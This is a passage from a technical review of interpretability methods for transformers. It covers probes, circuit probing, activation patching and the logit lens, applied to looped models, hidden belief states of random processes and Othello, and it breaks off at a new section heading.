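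The induction head uses the current token b to choose which position to attend to, but it copies c from that position. If its value matrix ignores the b that the first layer stored at c's position, and the tokens are random, a probe for b on the head's output scores at chance. *Progress on Attention* gives the example of a multiple-choice question, where the interesting logic is in choosing which answer to attend to.

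A different measurement can detect this kind of influence. *Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning* (2025) changes the name of one variable in an equation across 128 samples and measures the variance of each head's output relative to its average squared length. It finds that heads specialise in particular variables. In the two-position example, this test would show that the output depends on s, although no probe could decode s from it.

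### Variables that no later component reads

A high probe score on a head's output can overstate what later components use, because a head copies a whole chunk of the stream and they may need only part of it. For example, a previous-token head could copy a token's position along with its identity, while the induction head's key matrix maps the position part to zero. A probe would then read the position from the head's output even though no later head used it.

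Readability and importance diverge sharply in Head 1 of the astronomy model. When Zhang and colleagues set its output to zero, the R² of the model's redshift predictions, normally 0.931, fell by less than 0.001. Replacing its output with that from a galaxy at nearly the same redshift but with a very different spatial extent also had a negligible effect. Removing Head 3, the most important head, lowered R² by 0.052, although it ranked last in the probes for spatial extent and only sixth in those for redshift.

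The model may still use spatial extent, since replacing each galaxy's image with a compact spot of the same brightness reduced R² to 0.556. Later layers may read Head 1 without depending on it, because so much of the information is in the other eleven heads.

Choosing heads without labels avoids committing to a variable in advance. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, measured how many directions each head's output spans across a batch of inputs. A value near 1 means the output stays close to a single direction. In one 51-million-parameter model trained to recall a code word, this measure singled out four first-layer heads. Ablating them cut accuracy from about 0.96 to 0.20, while ablating four random heads from the same layer had no effect. A head with a low value can still carry information, since the length of its output vector along one direction can encode a number. Six training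 runs solved the task with different heads, so a head's role in one run may not carry over to another.

### Circuit probing

In *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) look for the weights that compute a variable. They freeze the model and learn a mask that switches individual neurons of one attention or MLP block on or off. They train the mask to make the block's outputs cluster by the variable's value, with a penalty that keeps the number of active neurons small. To score the mask, they take one output vector per value and assign each held-out output to the value with the nearest vector. They then remove the selected neurons from the full model to see how this affects its answers.

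One test of circuit probing used a one-layer transformer that computes a² − b² modulo 113. The model could do this by squaring both numbers and subtracting, or by multiplying a + b by a − b. After the attention block, circuit probes, linear probes and nonlinear probes all recovered a² and −b² almost perfectly but scored at floor level on a + b and a − b, so all three pointed to squaring. The null results don't mean that information about a + b was absent. Knowing both squares narrows a + b to at most four values, so an ideal decoder would be right about a quarter of the time.

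The methods gave different results on a model that had learned two tasks. Both tasks used a modulo 29, but one also used b modulo 31 and the other c modulo 23. At the final token, linear and circuit probes found the two variables that the current task required, while nonlinear probes could also decode the irrelevant one. Lepori and colleagues count this against nonlinear probes as a guide to what the model computes. But the final token is always the same separator, so attention must have brought information about the irrelevant number there. The nonlinear probes detected information that was present, but this doesn't show that the model used it.

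Ablating the circuit for the shared variable destroyed performance on both tasks. Ablating a circuit for a variable that only one task needed destroyed performance on that task but left some performance on the other. Erasing the linearly readable information from the residual stream did not reveal this division between shared and task-specific circuits.

The mask in circuit probing covers a whole attention block, so the method can find a variable that several heads contribute to, including the one hidden by cancelling noise. It would still miss the exclusive or of two copied bits, because the attention output doesn't cluster by that variable when an MLP has yet to combine the bits. The ablation is also clear to interpret only if the selected neurons do nothing besides compute the probed variable. Lepori and colleagues consider this unlikely to be entirely true, which is partly why they favour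 small circuits.

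## Following a chain of nodes: intermediate steps layer by layer

Sesodia and colleagues recorded the layer at which each intermediate node becomes readable, which the tree study did not. In their ring puzzle, the model has to name the node H steps from a start node. If the shuffled list of links contains 3→11, 11→6, 6→2 and 2→9, then four steps from node 3 lead to node 9, passing through 11, 6 and 2. Training rewarded only next-token predictions from the last layer, so it never rewarded the model for working out the intermediate nodes.

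Sesodia and colleagues compared two transformers that each perform 32 layers of computation. The ordinary transformer has 32 layers with separate weights and 25.7 million parameters. The looped transformer has four layers and 3.2 million parameters, and it applies those four layers eight times, using the output of each pass as the input to the next.

At a learning rate of 0.001, the looped model reached at least 80% accuracy at every distance from 1 to 15 in all five training runs, while the 32-layer model did so in none. At 0.0003, the looped model again succeeded in all five runs, and the 32-layer model succeeded in four. Both models can therefore solve the puzzle, and probes can show whether they solve it the same way.

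### When each hop becomes readable

At the space token before the answer, there are 33 depths to read, namely the embedding and the output of every layer, and each hop gets its own 16-way linear classifier at each depth. For four-hop questions, the onsets (the first layers with a selectivity of at least 0.5) were as follows, with one row per training run:

| Model | Hop 1 | Hop 2 | Hop 3 | Answer |
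|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looped, rate 0.001 | 8 | 11 | 15 | 16 |
| Looped, rate 0.0003 | 7 | 12 | 16 | 20 |
| Looped, rate 0.0003 | 8 | 13 | 20 | 24 |
| Looped, rate 0.0003 | 7 | 10 | 12 | 16 |
| 32-layer, rate 0.0003 | 26 | 28 | 29 | 30 |
| 32-layer, rate 0.0003 | 17 | 25 | 29 | 30 |
| 32-layer, rate 0.0003 | 25 | 28 | 32 | 31 |
| 32-layer, rate 0.001, extra loss | 16 | 17 | 20 | 28 |
| 32-layer, rate 0.001, extra loss | 10 | 17 | 22 | 24 |

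In the looped model, the hops appear in order and usually a few layers apart, a pattern Sesodia and colleagues call a staircase. In one run of the 32-layer model, no node beyond the start is readable for 25 layers, and then all four appear between layers 26 and 30. The other two runs follow this pattern less closely. In one, hop 1 appears at layer 17, and in the other, the answer passes the threshold a layer before hop 3.

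The model may have used the first 25 layers for computation that led to the late burst. It may have followed the ring at another position and copied the nodes over, or held them in a form that a linear probe can't read. It may also have spent those layers on preparation and then followed the links quickly. Four hops in five layers is close to the tree model's pace.

At the higher learning rate, the 32-layer model answered only 7% to 17% of questions correctly, where chance is 6%. No hop after hop 1 became readable, and hop 1 did so only at layer 27 or later, if at all. Adding a next-token loss at layers 8, 16 and 24 let two of five runs solve the puzzle, and in those two runs the hops became readable at layers spread across the network. The extra loss changed where the hops became readable even though it rewards early layers only for predicting the answer.

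*When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect for memorised facts about invented people. The researchers fitted a decoder at each depth. Ordinary models of the same width and total depth reached half of their final score only after 81% to 88% of their layers, whereas looped models reached half of theirs after 23% to 65%. When the researchers applied the loss after every loop, with a separate normalisation step for each, the facts were almost fully readable after the first loop in all eight configurations. A late onset can therefore result from where training applies its loss, and doesn't necessarily mean that the computation needs that many layers.

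### Hops per iteration

If each iteration carried out one step of an algorithm, hop 5 would become readable in iteration 5 regardless of the number of iterations. To test this, Sesodia and colleagues divided the 32 layers differently and examined eight-hop questions in runs with at least 95% accuracy. With a two-layer block and 16 iterations, two of three runs advanced about one hop per iteration and finished by iteration 12. With a four-layer block and eight iterations, the first hop took about two iterations, and a later iteration made up the delay by covering two hops. With an eight-layer block and four iterations, both runs covered several hops in single iterations and reached the answer within the fourth.

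The pace therefore adapts to the number of iterations used in training. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?*, found the same in looped models that output running products of permutations. Models with as many iterations as inputs solved one more position per iteration, models with half as many solved two, and models with a quarter as many solved four. They measured this from the models' outputs, so their result doesn't depend on probes.

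The looped ring model also adds a learned vector at the start of each iteration, which marks the iteration's number and might serve as a hop counter. Without this vector, three of four runs still solved the puzzle, and their hops became readable in order.

A ring also offers a shortcut, since 12 steps forward lead to the same node as four steps back. Sesodia and colleagues checked both routes in one run with 16 iterations. All 12 nodes on the forward route reached a selectivity of at least 0.92, while the three intermediate nodes on the backward route peaked at 0.29. Even 0.29 could arise without a backward walk, because someone who knew the start and the 12 forward nodes could guess each of the remaining three with an accuracy of one third. However, the stream may not hold all of those nodes at once.

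### Leakage, shuffled labels and an untrained model

In an earlier version of the analysis, Sesodia and colleagues split the 25,000 questions at random, 80 to 20, without keeping questions from the same prompt together. About 99.8% of test questions then had at least one other question about the same ring in the training set. For about 19% of them, a training question about that ring also had the same start node, and so the same node at every hop. A probe could score well by recognising these repeats, without learning how the model represents nodes in general. Splitting by prompt removes the problem, because with 1.3 trillion possible rings, two prompts are very unlikely to share one.

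The leak seems to have made little difference. For one looped run, the old split gave onsets at layers 8, 12, 16 and 16, and the new one gave 8, 11, 15 and 16. These agree, because the old analysis read the stream only after every fourth layer and so would have recorded onsets at 11 and 15 as 12 and 16. The results for the 32-layer model at the higher learning rate, with and without the extra loss, still come from the old split. Leakage tends to raise scores, so it shouldn't have caused the failures there, but it could have made the onsets with the extra loss appear slightly too early.

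Probes fitted to shuffled labels never scored above 0.19, where chance is 0.0625. That is far below the real scores, which are close to 1, but it is still higher than expected. With 5,000 test questions, random error is only about 0.003, so a control with nothing to learn should score much closer to chance. Sesodia and colleagues don't explain the gap. They may have shuffled only the training labels and tested on the real ones. If the activations form 16 tight clusters, one per node, the control probe would give each cluster whichever shuffled label was most common in it. Its accuracy would then be 0.19 if three of the 16 labels happened to be correct, and zero if none were.

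The best selectivities in one run, 0.95 to 0.97, fit this explanation. They exceed the 0.94 that a perfect probe reaches when its control is exactly at chance, so these controls must have scored below chance.

Two probes can therefore rank differently by selectivity than by raw accuracy. A selectivity threshold of 0.5 requires a raw accuracy of 0.69 if the control scored 0.19, but only 0.50 if the control scored zero, so a probe with an accuracy of 0.6 would pass only in the second case. Differences of about a layer between onsets are weak evidence, including the single layer by which the answer precedes hop 3 in the table.

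In an untrained looped model, all probes scored within 0.008 of chance. Sesodia and colleagues take this as evidence that the signal comes from training, but the control may have been bound to give this result. They initialise to zero the matrices through which the looped model's attention and MLP sublayers write to the stream. If the untrained model had this initialisation, its sublayers added nothing and the stream at the space token was identical for every prompt, so no probe could beat chance. A better control would use nonzero random weights, as the 32-layer model has before training.

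### A correct answer without readable steps

In one run with 16 iterations, the model answered 99% of eight-hop questions correctly, but the probes for hops 2 to 7 never reached the threshold. This is weaker evidence that the information is absent than a null result would be, because a probe can miss the threshold and still detect something. On four-hop questions, the same run's selectivity peaked at 0.33 for hop 2 and 0.30 for hop 3, compared with 0.96 for both in a run with a clear staircase. The stream at the space token therefore did carry some information about these nodes, at least on the shorter questions.

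The logit lens gives a clue to what the stream carried. When Sesodia and colleagues stopped this run after iteration 13 of a four-hop question and applied the output layer, hop 2, hop 3 and the answer each got an average probability of 0.28. Perhaps the stream held all three nodes about equally strongly, with no linearly readable order. A probe for any one of them would then be right a third of the time, giving a selectivity of about 0.27, close to the measured values. Or perhaps the model moved faster on some prompts than on others, so that a third of the prompts were at each node. The probabilities for individual prompts would distinguish these explanations, because they would be spread evenly across the three nodes in the first case and concentrated on one node in the second.

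Another possible explanation is that the model followed the ring at a different token position. The tokens of the question come after all the links, so they can attend to the whole ring. In a looped model that follows chains of memorised facts, Massoli and colleagues decoded each intermediate entity at the token for the relation that leads to it. Probing every token of the ring question would show whether the missing hops are there.

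Probing across positions would show where the intermediate nodes are readable, but not whether the model uses them there. Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, asked the language model Qwen2.5-7B for the capital of a given city's country. From layer 12 on, a simple decoder could read the country at the last token of the prompt with 92% to 100% accuracy, but replacing the whole state there with one from a prompt about a city in another country had no effect up to layer 20. At the city's own token, the same replacement changed the answer to the other country's capital in 82% to 84% of prompts. A search across positions therefore needs patching as well as probes.

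The missing hops could also be encoded nonlinearly, and a nonlinear probe on the same activations might read them. But if the stream holds the start node and the links, a powerful enough probe could itself follow the ring. If the probe succeeded equally well after the first iteration, it would more likely be following the ring than reading stored hops.

Linear probes can even miss a linear code when its effect is small compared with everything else that varies between prompts. Merin looked for a digit copied from a word problem to the last token. Ordinary linear probes read it with 12% to 27% accuracy in four models, where chance is 10%. Merin then made ten versions of each problem that differed only in the digit and subtracted their average activation from each. The same kind of probe now averaged 79% to 88% in three of the models and more in the fourth. The ring prompts are probably less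 affected because they all have the same format. On arithmetic prompts that differed only in their numbers, Merin's ordinary probes read both numbers almost perfectly.

The model might also have skipped the missing hops. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* proves that about log₂ k layers are enough to follow k hops in a related task. The 2024 paper's construction combines two one-hop jumps into a two-hop jump, two of those into a four-hop jump, and so on. In a six-layer model trained on up to 16 hops, attention in layers two through six matched jumps of 1, 1, 2, 3 and 8 hops, respectively. A ring model that doubled its jumps wouldn't need hops 3, 5, 6 and 7. It would still pass through hops 2 and 4 at the space token, unless other positions prepared the longer jumps. Probing each of those positions for the node two or four steps beyond its own could test for this.

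A model could also answer an eight-hop question on a 16-node ring by walking eight steps backward, which leads to the same answer without touching hops 1 to 7. The check for a backward walk used a different run from the one with the missing hops. In the run with the missing hops, hop 1 is readable, and hops 2 and 3 are also weak on four-hop questions, where the backward route takes 12 steps. A purely backward walk is therefore unlikely, though probes for the backward nodes could easily settle the question. The intermediate scores and the lens results make a blurred forward walk the most plausible explanation, at least for four-hop questions.

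### What the output layer reads and what patching changes

With the four-layer block and eight iterations, the logit lens also shows the staircase in one run. On eight-hop questions, stopping after iteration 4 gives hop 4 a probability of 0.53, and stopping after iteration 7 gives hop 7 a probability of 1.00. Nodes the walk has already passed never get a probability above 0.10. The probes can still read a passed node for about two more iterations, with at least half its peak selectivity. The residual stream thus keeps earlier nodes for a while in a form that has little effect on the output layer's predictions.

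The lens matches the staircase in only one run for each number of iterations. In the other runs, the output layer gives only the answer, often not until the last iteration. Probes and the logit lens read the same vector here, so a difference in position can't explain why their results differ. The lens uses fixed directions learned in training for the final state, while a probe can learn new ones at every layer. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) reports a similar delay in the language model Qwen3-4B. Linear probes for sums and carries passed 80% accuracy from about layer 24, while the logit lens gave nothing useful until about layer 30.

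The gap matters for a looped model that Lam-Muir (2026) trained on chains of memorised facts, described in *The Ignition Is Real, and It Lives at the Readout*. No intermediate entity met a preset criterion for its rank under the output layer, and Lam-Muir lists the model among those without decodable intermediates. Massoli and colleagues studied models of the same design, and their probes recovered the intermediate entities in chain order. When they instead applied the output layer at the answer position, it gave the start entity, or an intermediate entity other than the last, in at most 6.7% of chains. These two measurements differ in both decoder and position, so either could explain the contrast.

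Sesodia and colleagues tested patching on pairs of six-hop questions with the same ring but different start nodes. After a chosen iteration, they copied the states at the space token and the first answer digit from one question, the donor, into the other. In two of three runs, every answer became the donor's when they patched after iteration 2 or later. The third run needed a patch after iteration 6.

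The patch shows that from iteration 2 on, those two runs no longer depended on the original start node elsewhere in the prompt. It doesn't show that they continued from hop 2, because copying the start node would have the same effect if the model then followed all six links. In the run that needed six iterations, the copied state may already have contained the finished answer.

A stricter test used a donor with the same start node but a different ring. If the donor's state after some iteration holds only the current node and the number of steps left, the patched model should follow the receiver's ring from that node and end at a predictable node. It did so in at most 19% of answers in one run, and no more often than chance in the other four. With 16 iterations, no run passed the test. The copied state may depend on the order of the links in the donor's prompt, or it may contain more of the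 donor's ring than the current node.

Massoli and colleagues got clearer results with memorised facts, where both prompts rely on the same stored knowledge. At one position in a looped model, they replaced only the part of the state that their probes used to identify the entity. On ten-hop chains, after the first loop, this changed the answer to the one implied by the new entity in 79% to 97% of cases, compared with 10% to 21% for random directions. Inserting the same entity from a chain that had reached it by a different route left the answer unchanged in more than 99.5% of cases.

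### The disagreement about Huginn

In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for intermediate steps in Huginn, a language model with 3.5 billion parameters and a looped block of four layers. They gave it problems such as 2·3 + 1, had it answer immediately, and tracked the ranks of the intermediate result, 6, and the answer, 7, over 16 iterations. If the model worked step by step, the 6 should rise to the top before the 7. On the 67 problems that qualified, both rose quickly and the answer mostly ranked higher. Lu and colleagues found little evidence of step-by-step reasoning but didn't rule it out. They also noticed that the two ranks switched places around iteration 6 in most examples, and left this for later work.

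They read the states with the logit lens and with a "coda lens" that first applies Huginn's two final layers. Which lens gave digits depended on the layer. After the first layer of the loop, the logit lens gave digits and the coda lens gave words such as "answer". After the fourth layer, the coda lens gave digits and the logit lens gave unrelated words such as "friendships".

Sesodia and colleagues suggest that the lack of trained probes explains part of the disagreement. Their results support this, since the logit lens would have missed the staircase in most of their looped models. They also point to Huginn's training, which used a varying number of iterations and passed gradients through only the last eight. This put less pressure on it to settle on a fixed pace. Huginn also trained on ordinary text, which doesn't specify a correct node for each step. Position could matter too, because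 Lu and colleagues read only the last token, and Huginn could have computed 2·3 at an earlier one.

Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, give another reason to distrust a single decoder. They used Huginn's average derivatives to translate earlier states into later ones, then applied the output layer. Huginn carried content through all 16 iterations, but the translation worked across only about two. They didn't trace the steps of an arithmetic problem, so their result doesn't show that Huginn computes the 6 first.

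Lu and colleagues also found that going from 4 to 32 iterations raised Huginn's accuracy on school word problems only from 3.1% to 4.9%, compared with at least 24.9% when it wrote out its steps. The extra iterations clearly helped little, but a model can compute an intermediate result and still get the answer wrong. A much more direct test would be to train probes for the intermediate result at every token of the problem, then patch wherever they succeed.

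## Hidden variables of the process that generates the data

In the ring puzzle, the prompt determines every intermediate node. Other experiments generate tokens from a random process whose hidden state the tokens only partly reveal. The model learns to predict the next token without access to the hidden state. Even a perfect predictor could only assign probabilities to the possible states. This probability distribution, given the tokens so far, is called the belief state. It is a natural target for a probe because it contains all the information in those tokens that helps predict later ones.

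### One update with numbers

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues trained a small transformer on Mess3, a process with three hidden states, each with its own token (A, B or C). At each step, the process stays in its current state with probability 0.9 or moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. The resulting state then emits its own token with probability 0.85 and each of the other two with probability 0.075.

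Before the first token, each state has a probability of one third. If the first token is A, the belief becomes 0.85 for state A and 0.075 for each of the others. If the next token is B, the update goes as follows:

| Step | State A | State B | State C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief after the first token | 0.850 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| Allow for a possible move | 0.773 | 0.114 | 0.114 |
| Multiply by the probability of emitting B | 0.058 | 0.097 | 0.009 |
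| Divide by the total, 0.163 | 0.355 | 0.593 | 0.052 |

In matrix form, the new belief is η′ = ηT(x) / (ηT(x)1). Here η is the old belief as a row vector, 1 is a column of ones, and entry (i, j) of T(x) is the probability of moving from state i to state j and emitting x.

Reversing the tokens to B then A would give 0.593, 0.355 and 0.052, so the belief depends on the order of the tokens as well as their counts. The beliefs after all possible sequences form a fractal when plotted in a triangle where each corner represents certainty about one state.

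### Reading beliefs from the last layer

The transformer had four layers with one head each, a residual stream of 64 dimensions and a context of ten tokens. Shai and colleagues fitted a linear regression from the stream after the last layer to the probabilities of the three hidden states, using every possible input sequence. The regression reproduced the fractal with a mean squared error of 0.0004. Always predicting one third for each state would give an error of at least 0.13 after a single token.

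When the regression was fitted on 20% of the data, its error on the other 80% was similar. When it was fitted to shuffled beliefs, it mapped every input to the centre of the triangle. The fractal also emerged gradually during training, so the architecture alone doesn't explain it.

In Mess3, the belief can be calculated directly from the next-token probabilities. For example, the probability that the next token is A equals 0.114 plus 0.659 times the belief in state A. Any model that predicts well must therefore have the belief in its last layer in some form. It is less certain to be there in linear form, because the output layer works with logarithms of probabilities.

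When a probe predicts the actual hidden state instead of the belief, its accuracy should be compared with that of an optimal observer as well as with chance. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) hid a variable with eight states in text. From the best single layer, a regression predicted the beliefs with an R² of 0.49, and its top choice was the true state 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for an optimal observer. A regression on a control model also picked the true state more often than chance, although its R² for the beliefs was low, so R² was the more demanding test.

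### A code spread over several layers

In Shai and colleagues' second process, different beliefs can give the same next-token prediction. The process emits two random bits, then their exclusive or, and starts again. For an observer who knows where each group of three begins, the next bit is a fair coin toss in three cases: at the start of a group, after a first bit of 0, and after a first bit of 1. The observer's beliefs in these cases differ in what they imply for later bits. If the next bit is 0, the bit after it is random in the first case, must be 0 in the second, and must be 1 in the third.

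An observer who joins partway through must also work out where the groups begin. Including these cases, there are 36 belief states.

The regression recovered the geometry of the belief states poorly from any single layer, including the last, but it worked well when the researchers joined the streams of all layers into one long vector. Distances between pairs of belief states in this readout matched the true distances between beliefs with an R² of 0.95, but matched the distances between next-token predictions with an R² of only 0.31.

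A weak probe result at one layer doesn't rule out that the network encodes the variable across several layers. Suppose a belief coordinate is the sum of two independent quantities, u and v, with equal variance. Layer 2 holds u, and by layer 4 the network has erased u and written v. A probe on either layer alone has an R² of 0.5, while a probe on both layers together has an R² of 1.

The last layer's output is used only to predict the next token, so it can drop distinctions that matter only for later tokens. Later positions can still use those distinctions because their attention heads read earlier layers of the current position. In the example, a head in layer 3 could read u and one in layer 5 could read v. But no single component reads the joined vector, so the probe's success doesn't show that the network ever has the whole belief in one place.

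The joined vector also gives the regression at least 256 inputs instead of 64, while the process can produce at most 512 different ten-bit sequences. The paper describes its held-out and shuffled controls only for Mess3. However, with the number of inputs unchanged, the error for the exclusive-or process fell as the model's predictions improved, so the size of the vector can't be the whole explanation.

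A transformer can predict well without representing its beliefs linearly. Shai and colleagues cite one with hand-set weights that does so while solving the exclusive-or process perfectly. The finding that training produces a linear code is therefore empirical. They tested whether the beliefs are readable, but not whether the network updates them by Bayes' rule.

### How attention approximates the update

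The exact update works through the tokens in order, whereas attention adds contributions from all of them at once. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) studied how one-layer transformers handle this difference on variants of Mess3. They proposed that attention starts from the belief before any token and adds a separate correction for each token, as if that token were the only evidence.

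In one of their variants, the state stays the same with probability 0.7 and emits its own letter with probability 0.6. After A and then B, adding the corrections gives probabilities of 0.347, 0.527 and 0.127 for the three states. This is close to the exact update, which gives 0.316, 0.513 and 0.171 because it also accounts for how the two tokens interact.

The trained networks fit this account well. The attention weights hardly depended on which tokens were present and shrank with distance n roughly as (1 − 3x)ⁿ, where x is the probability of moving to one particular other state. The activations formed a fractal resembling the sums after attention, and the fractal of exact beliefs after the MLP. The match was closest when a state emitted its own letter with probability between 0.2 and 0.6, a range that excludes the original Mess3.

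A belief probe could therefore improve at the MLP even though attention had already brought in all the evidence. The account also predicts that a network needs a second head when x exceeds one third. In that range, 1 − 3x is negative, so a token's influence changes sign with every step. One head can't produce this pattern because attention weights are never negative. Networks with one head represented the beliefs incompletely and predicted worse. In networks with two heads, one head added its contributions and the other wrote in the opposite direction.

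After attention, the represented belief can also be much coarser than the true one. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) examined 45 small models that infer a hidden cause from its effects. After attention, the belief coordinate had only three values, for positive, negative and conflicting evidence, although the true belief had five. A probe can score high despite this loss. If the five values were equally common and equally spaced, their sign alone would predict them with an R² of 0.9.

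### When variables become readable during training

In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) combined five independent hidden processes into one stream of tokens. Each of the 432 tokens stood for one combination of the five outputs, but nothing in the data revealed this. A linear regression recovered the beliefs about all five processes, and its error fell steadily during training.

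The regression can't show whether the network encodes a separate belief about each process or one joint belief about all 243 combinations of states. The belief about a single process is a sum of joint probabilities, so a linear probe could read it from either code. The number of dimensions is more informative, since a joint code needs 242 and separate codes need only ten. In the trained network, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the activation variance, compared with about 100 before training and the 135 that a joint code would have needed.

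The researchers then replaced some tokens with random ones, which meant separate beliefs were no longer enough for optimal prediction. The networks' activations still shrank to about ten dimensions within hundreds of training steps, but when the noise was strong, they later expanded again. A probe's result can therefore depend heavily on when in training the researcher applies it.

*Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside—Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models* (Parley, 2026) connects readability to drops in the training loss. The sentences come from a random grammar with eight symbols per level. A symbol at the top expands into two or three symbols, each of these expands again, and the third expansion produces the tokens. The network predicts the last token from all the others.

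Parley tested the network on sentences in which every symbol splits into three, which gives 27 tokens. Only about one in 8,000 training sentences had this shape. The loss fell in stages, and Parley fitted probes to one checkpoint per stage. Each probe read the last position of the tokens that its variable generates, because earlier positions can't attend to all of them. The losses below follow from Parley's approximate formulas:

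| Stage | Expected loss (nats) | Newly readable variable | Training step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 1.21 | none of the three | 1,024 |
| 1b | 0.69 | parent of tokens 22–24 | 16,384 |
| 2 | 0.35 | parent of tokens 19–21 | 262,144 |
| 3 | 0.26 | ancestor of tokens 1–9 | 2,097,152 |

In stage 1a, the network predicts from the last two visible tokens but cannot determine whether the missing token completes a group of two or three. Recognising tokens 22–24 as a group of three largely settles this, because the missing token then almost certainly completes another group of three. In later stages, the network uses more of the tree.

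The match between stages and variables is impressive, but one checkpoint per stage is too few to show whether a variable became readable before the loss fell. Parley also didn't intervene on the variables.

Probe accuracy for these variables levelled off by the middle layer in both six-layer and 12-layer networks. Probes for the missing token, placed at the last position, kept improving through the second half of the layers. Parley compares this to the inside-outside algorithm, which works up the tree to find which symbols could have produced each stretch of text, then works back down to predict the missing token. The probe results fit this description, but other procedures could make the variables readable in the same order.

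If a variable takes about three layers in one network and six in the other, its onset is weak evidence of how many layers the computation requires. The looped ring models likewise adapted their pace to the number of iterations. Onset also depends on the task. When Parley trained a three-layer network only on sentences with the all-threes shape, the best prediction for stage n was already readable after layer n. Three-layer networks trained on varying shapes never reached the final loss.

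### Readability and share of variance

The 95% criterion in the five-process experiment leaves out directions with little variance, but a probe can use them. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, 10u and v, where u and v are independent and have equal variance. A probe can recover v perfectly from the second coordinate, although v accounts for only about 1% of the activation's variance. Probe R² is the share of the variable's variance that the activation predicts, whereas the share of the activation's variance that the variable explains depends on how strongly the network encodes everything else.

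A variable can also explain all of an activation's variance even though a linear probe predicts its exact value poorly. For example, if the variable has 32 equally common values and the activation records only whether the value is in the upper or lower half, a linear probe for which of the 32 values it is has an R² of only about 0.03.

In *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026) measured both quantities in a five-layer transformer trained on sentences from a binary tree. Each sentence has 32 tokens and 31 hidden variables above them, each with 32 possible values. To find the shares, they reversed the usual probe by predicting the activation from all 63 variables at once.

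In layer 3, a variable that governs eight tokens explained about 10% of the activation variance or less, but a probe could still read it with an R² of about 1. The probe could separate it from the larger signals because it had its own directions. At the end of the first eight tokens, by contrast, one variable explained most of the variance after each of the first three layers. The parent of the last two tokens explained 92% after layer 1, the variable above the last four tokens explained 79% after layer 2, and the variable above all eight explained 83% after layer 3.

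Probes can also pick up a variable that the activation doesn't encode separately. Cagnetta and Acevedo found that probes for a parent reached an R² of 0.11 to 0.23 wherever the activation encoded its children. In their grammar, a given token is the first member of about eight allowed pairs, so it narrows its parent to at most about eight of the 32 values. If the eight pairs have different and equally likely parent values, the token alone gives an R² of about 0.10. The reversed regression avoids this problem by attributing to the parent only what the other variables don't explain.

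This analysis adds up separate effects, so it can't attribute a function of several variables to any one of them. In the last layer, it left more than 30% of the variance unexplained at two thirds of the positions. If a variable explains only a small share of the variance there, the network may have combined it with others. All of these results come from one grammar and one training run.

Variance also affects whether a probe's direction is useful for interventions. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) tested this on the original Mess3 network in *Pretty Linear Liars*. When directions are uncorrelated, ordinary linear regression gives each one a weight equal to its covariance with the target divided by its own variance. If the target has variance 1, a direction with variance 1 and covariance 0.5 explains 25% of the target's variance and gets a weight of 0.5. A direction with variance 0.0001 and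 covariance 0.001 explains only 1% but gets a weight of 10.

Ridge regression penalises large weights, which in effect adds a constant to each variance. With a constant of 0.01, the weights become about 0.50 and 0.10.

Emneby and colleagues steered the network by changing its activation until the probe gave a chosen belief, then compared the network's next-token probabilities with those the belief implies. The ordinary regression probe read beliefs about 40 times more accurately than the best ridge probe, but steering with it had almost no effect. The squared error after steering was 0.214 with ordinary regression and 0.002 with ridge. Testing the probes on held-out data didn't reveal the problem, because ordinary regression was still about ten times more accurate than ridge.

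A single direction with almost no variance held 91.5% of the ordinary probe's squared weight. Steering with that probe therefore changed the activation mostly along this direction, which barely affected the output. Steering with the ridge probe worked, so the ordinary probe's failure doesn't mean that the belief has no effect on the output. The researchers had picked the ridge penalty that steered best, which would give the ridge probe some advantage but is unlikely to explain a hundredfold one.

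They intervened at the final normalisation step, just before the output layer. Their result shows that the output depends on the belief there, as expected in a process where the belief and the next-token probabilities determine each other. To test whether the network also uses beliefs to compute later beliefs, researchers would need to steer an earlier layer and check the predictions at later positions.

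## Othello: a weak linear result caused by the choice of labels

In the board game Othello, the moves completely determine the hidden state. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of the same colour, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so knowing who placed it isn't enough to know its current colour.

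Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer to predict the next move in 20 million Othello games of random legal moves, as described in *Emergent World Representations*. The model has eight layers with eight attention heads each and a 512-dimensional residual stream. Each token gives only the square of a move, not the player's colour. The trained model's top prediction was illegal in 0.01% of cases, compared with 93.29% for an untrained model. Memorised games can't explain this, because the error rate was only 0.02% when the researchers chose one of the four possible first moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data.

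They then fitted probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. The table gives the error rates in per cent after each layer:

| Layer | Linear, untrained network | Linear, trained network | Nonlinear, untrained network | Nonlinear, trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.7 | 21.9 | 25.5 | 11.3 |
| 2 | 27.1 | 20.5 | 25.4 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 27.6 | 20.4 | 25.5 | 4.8 |
| 4 | 28.0 | 20.6 | 25.8 | 3.4 |
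| 5 | 28.3 | 21.1 | 26.0 | 2.4 |
| 6 | 28.5 | 21.6 | 26.2 | 1.8 |
| 7 | 28.7 | 22.2 | 26.2 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 28.9 | 23.1 | 26.4 | 4.6 |

Training lowered the linear probe's error by only five to seven percentage points, while the nonlinear probe became almost perfect. Li and colleagues concluded that the board representation appeared to be "nonlinear in an essential way".

### Mine and theirs instead of black and white

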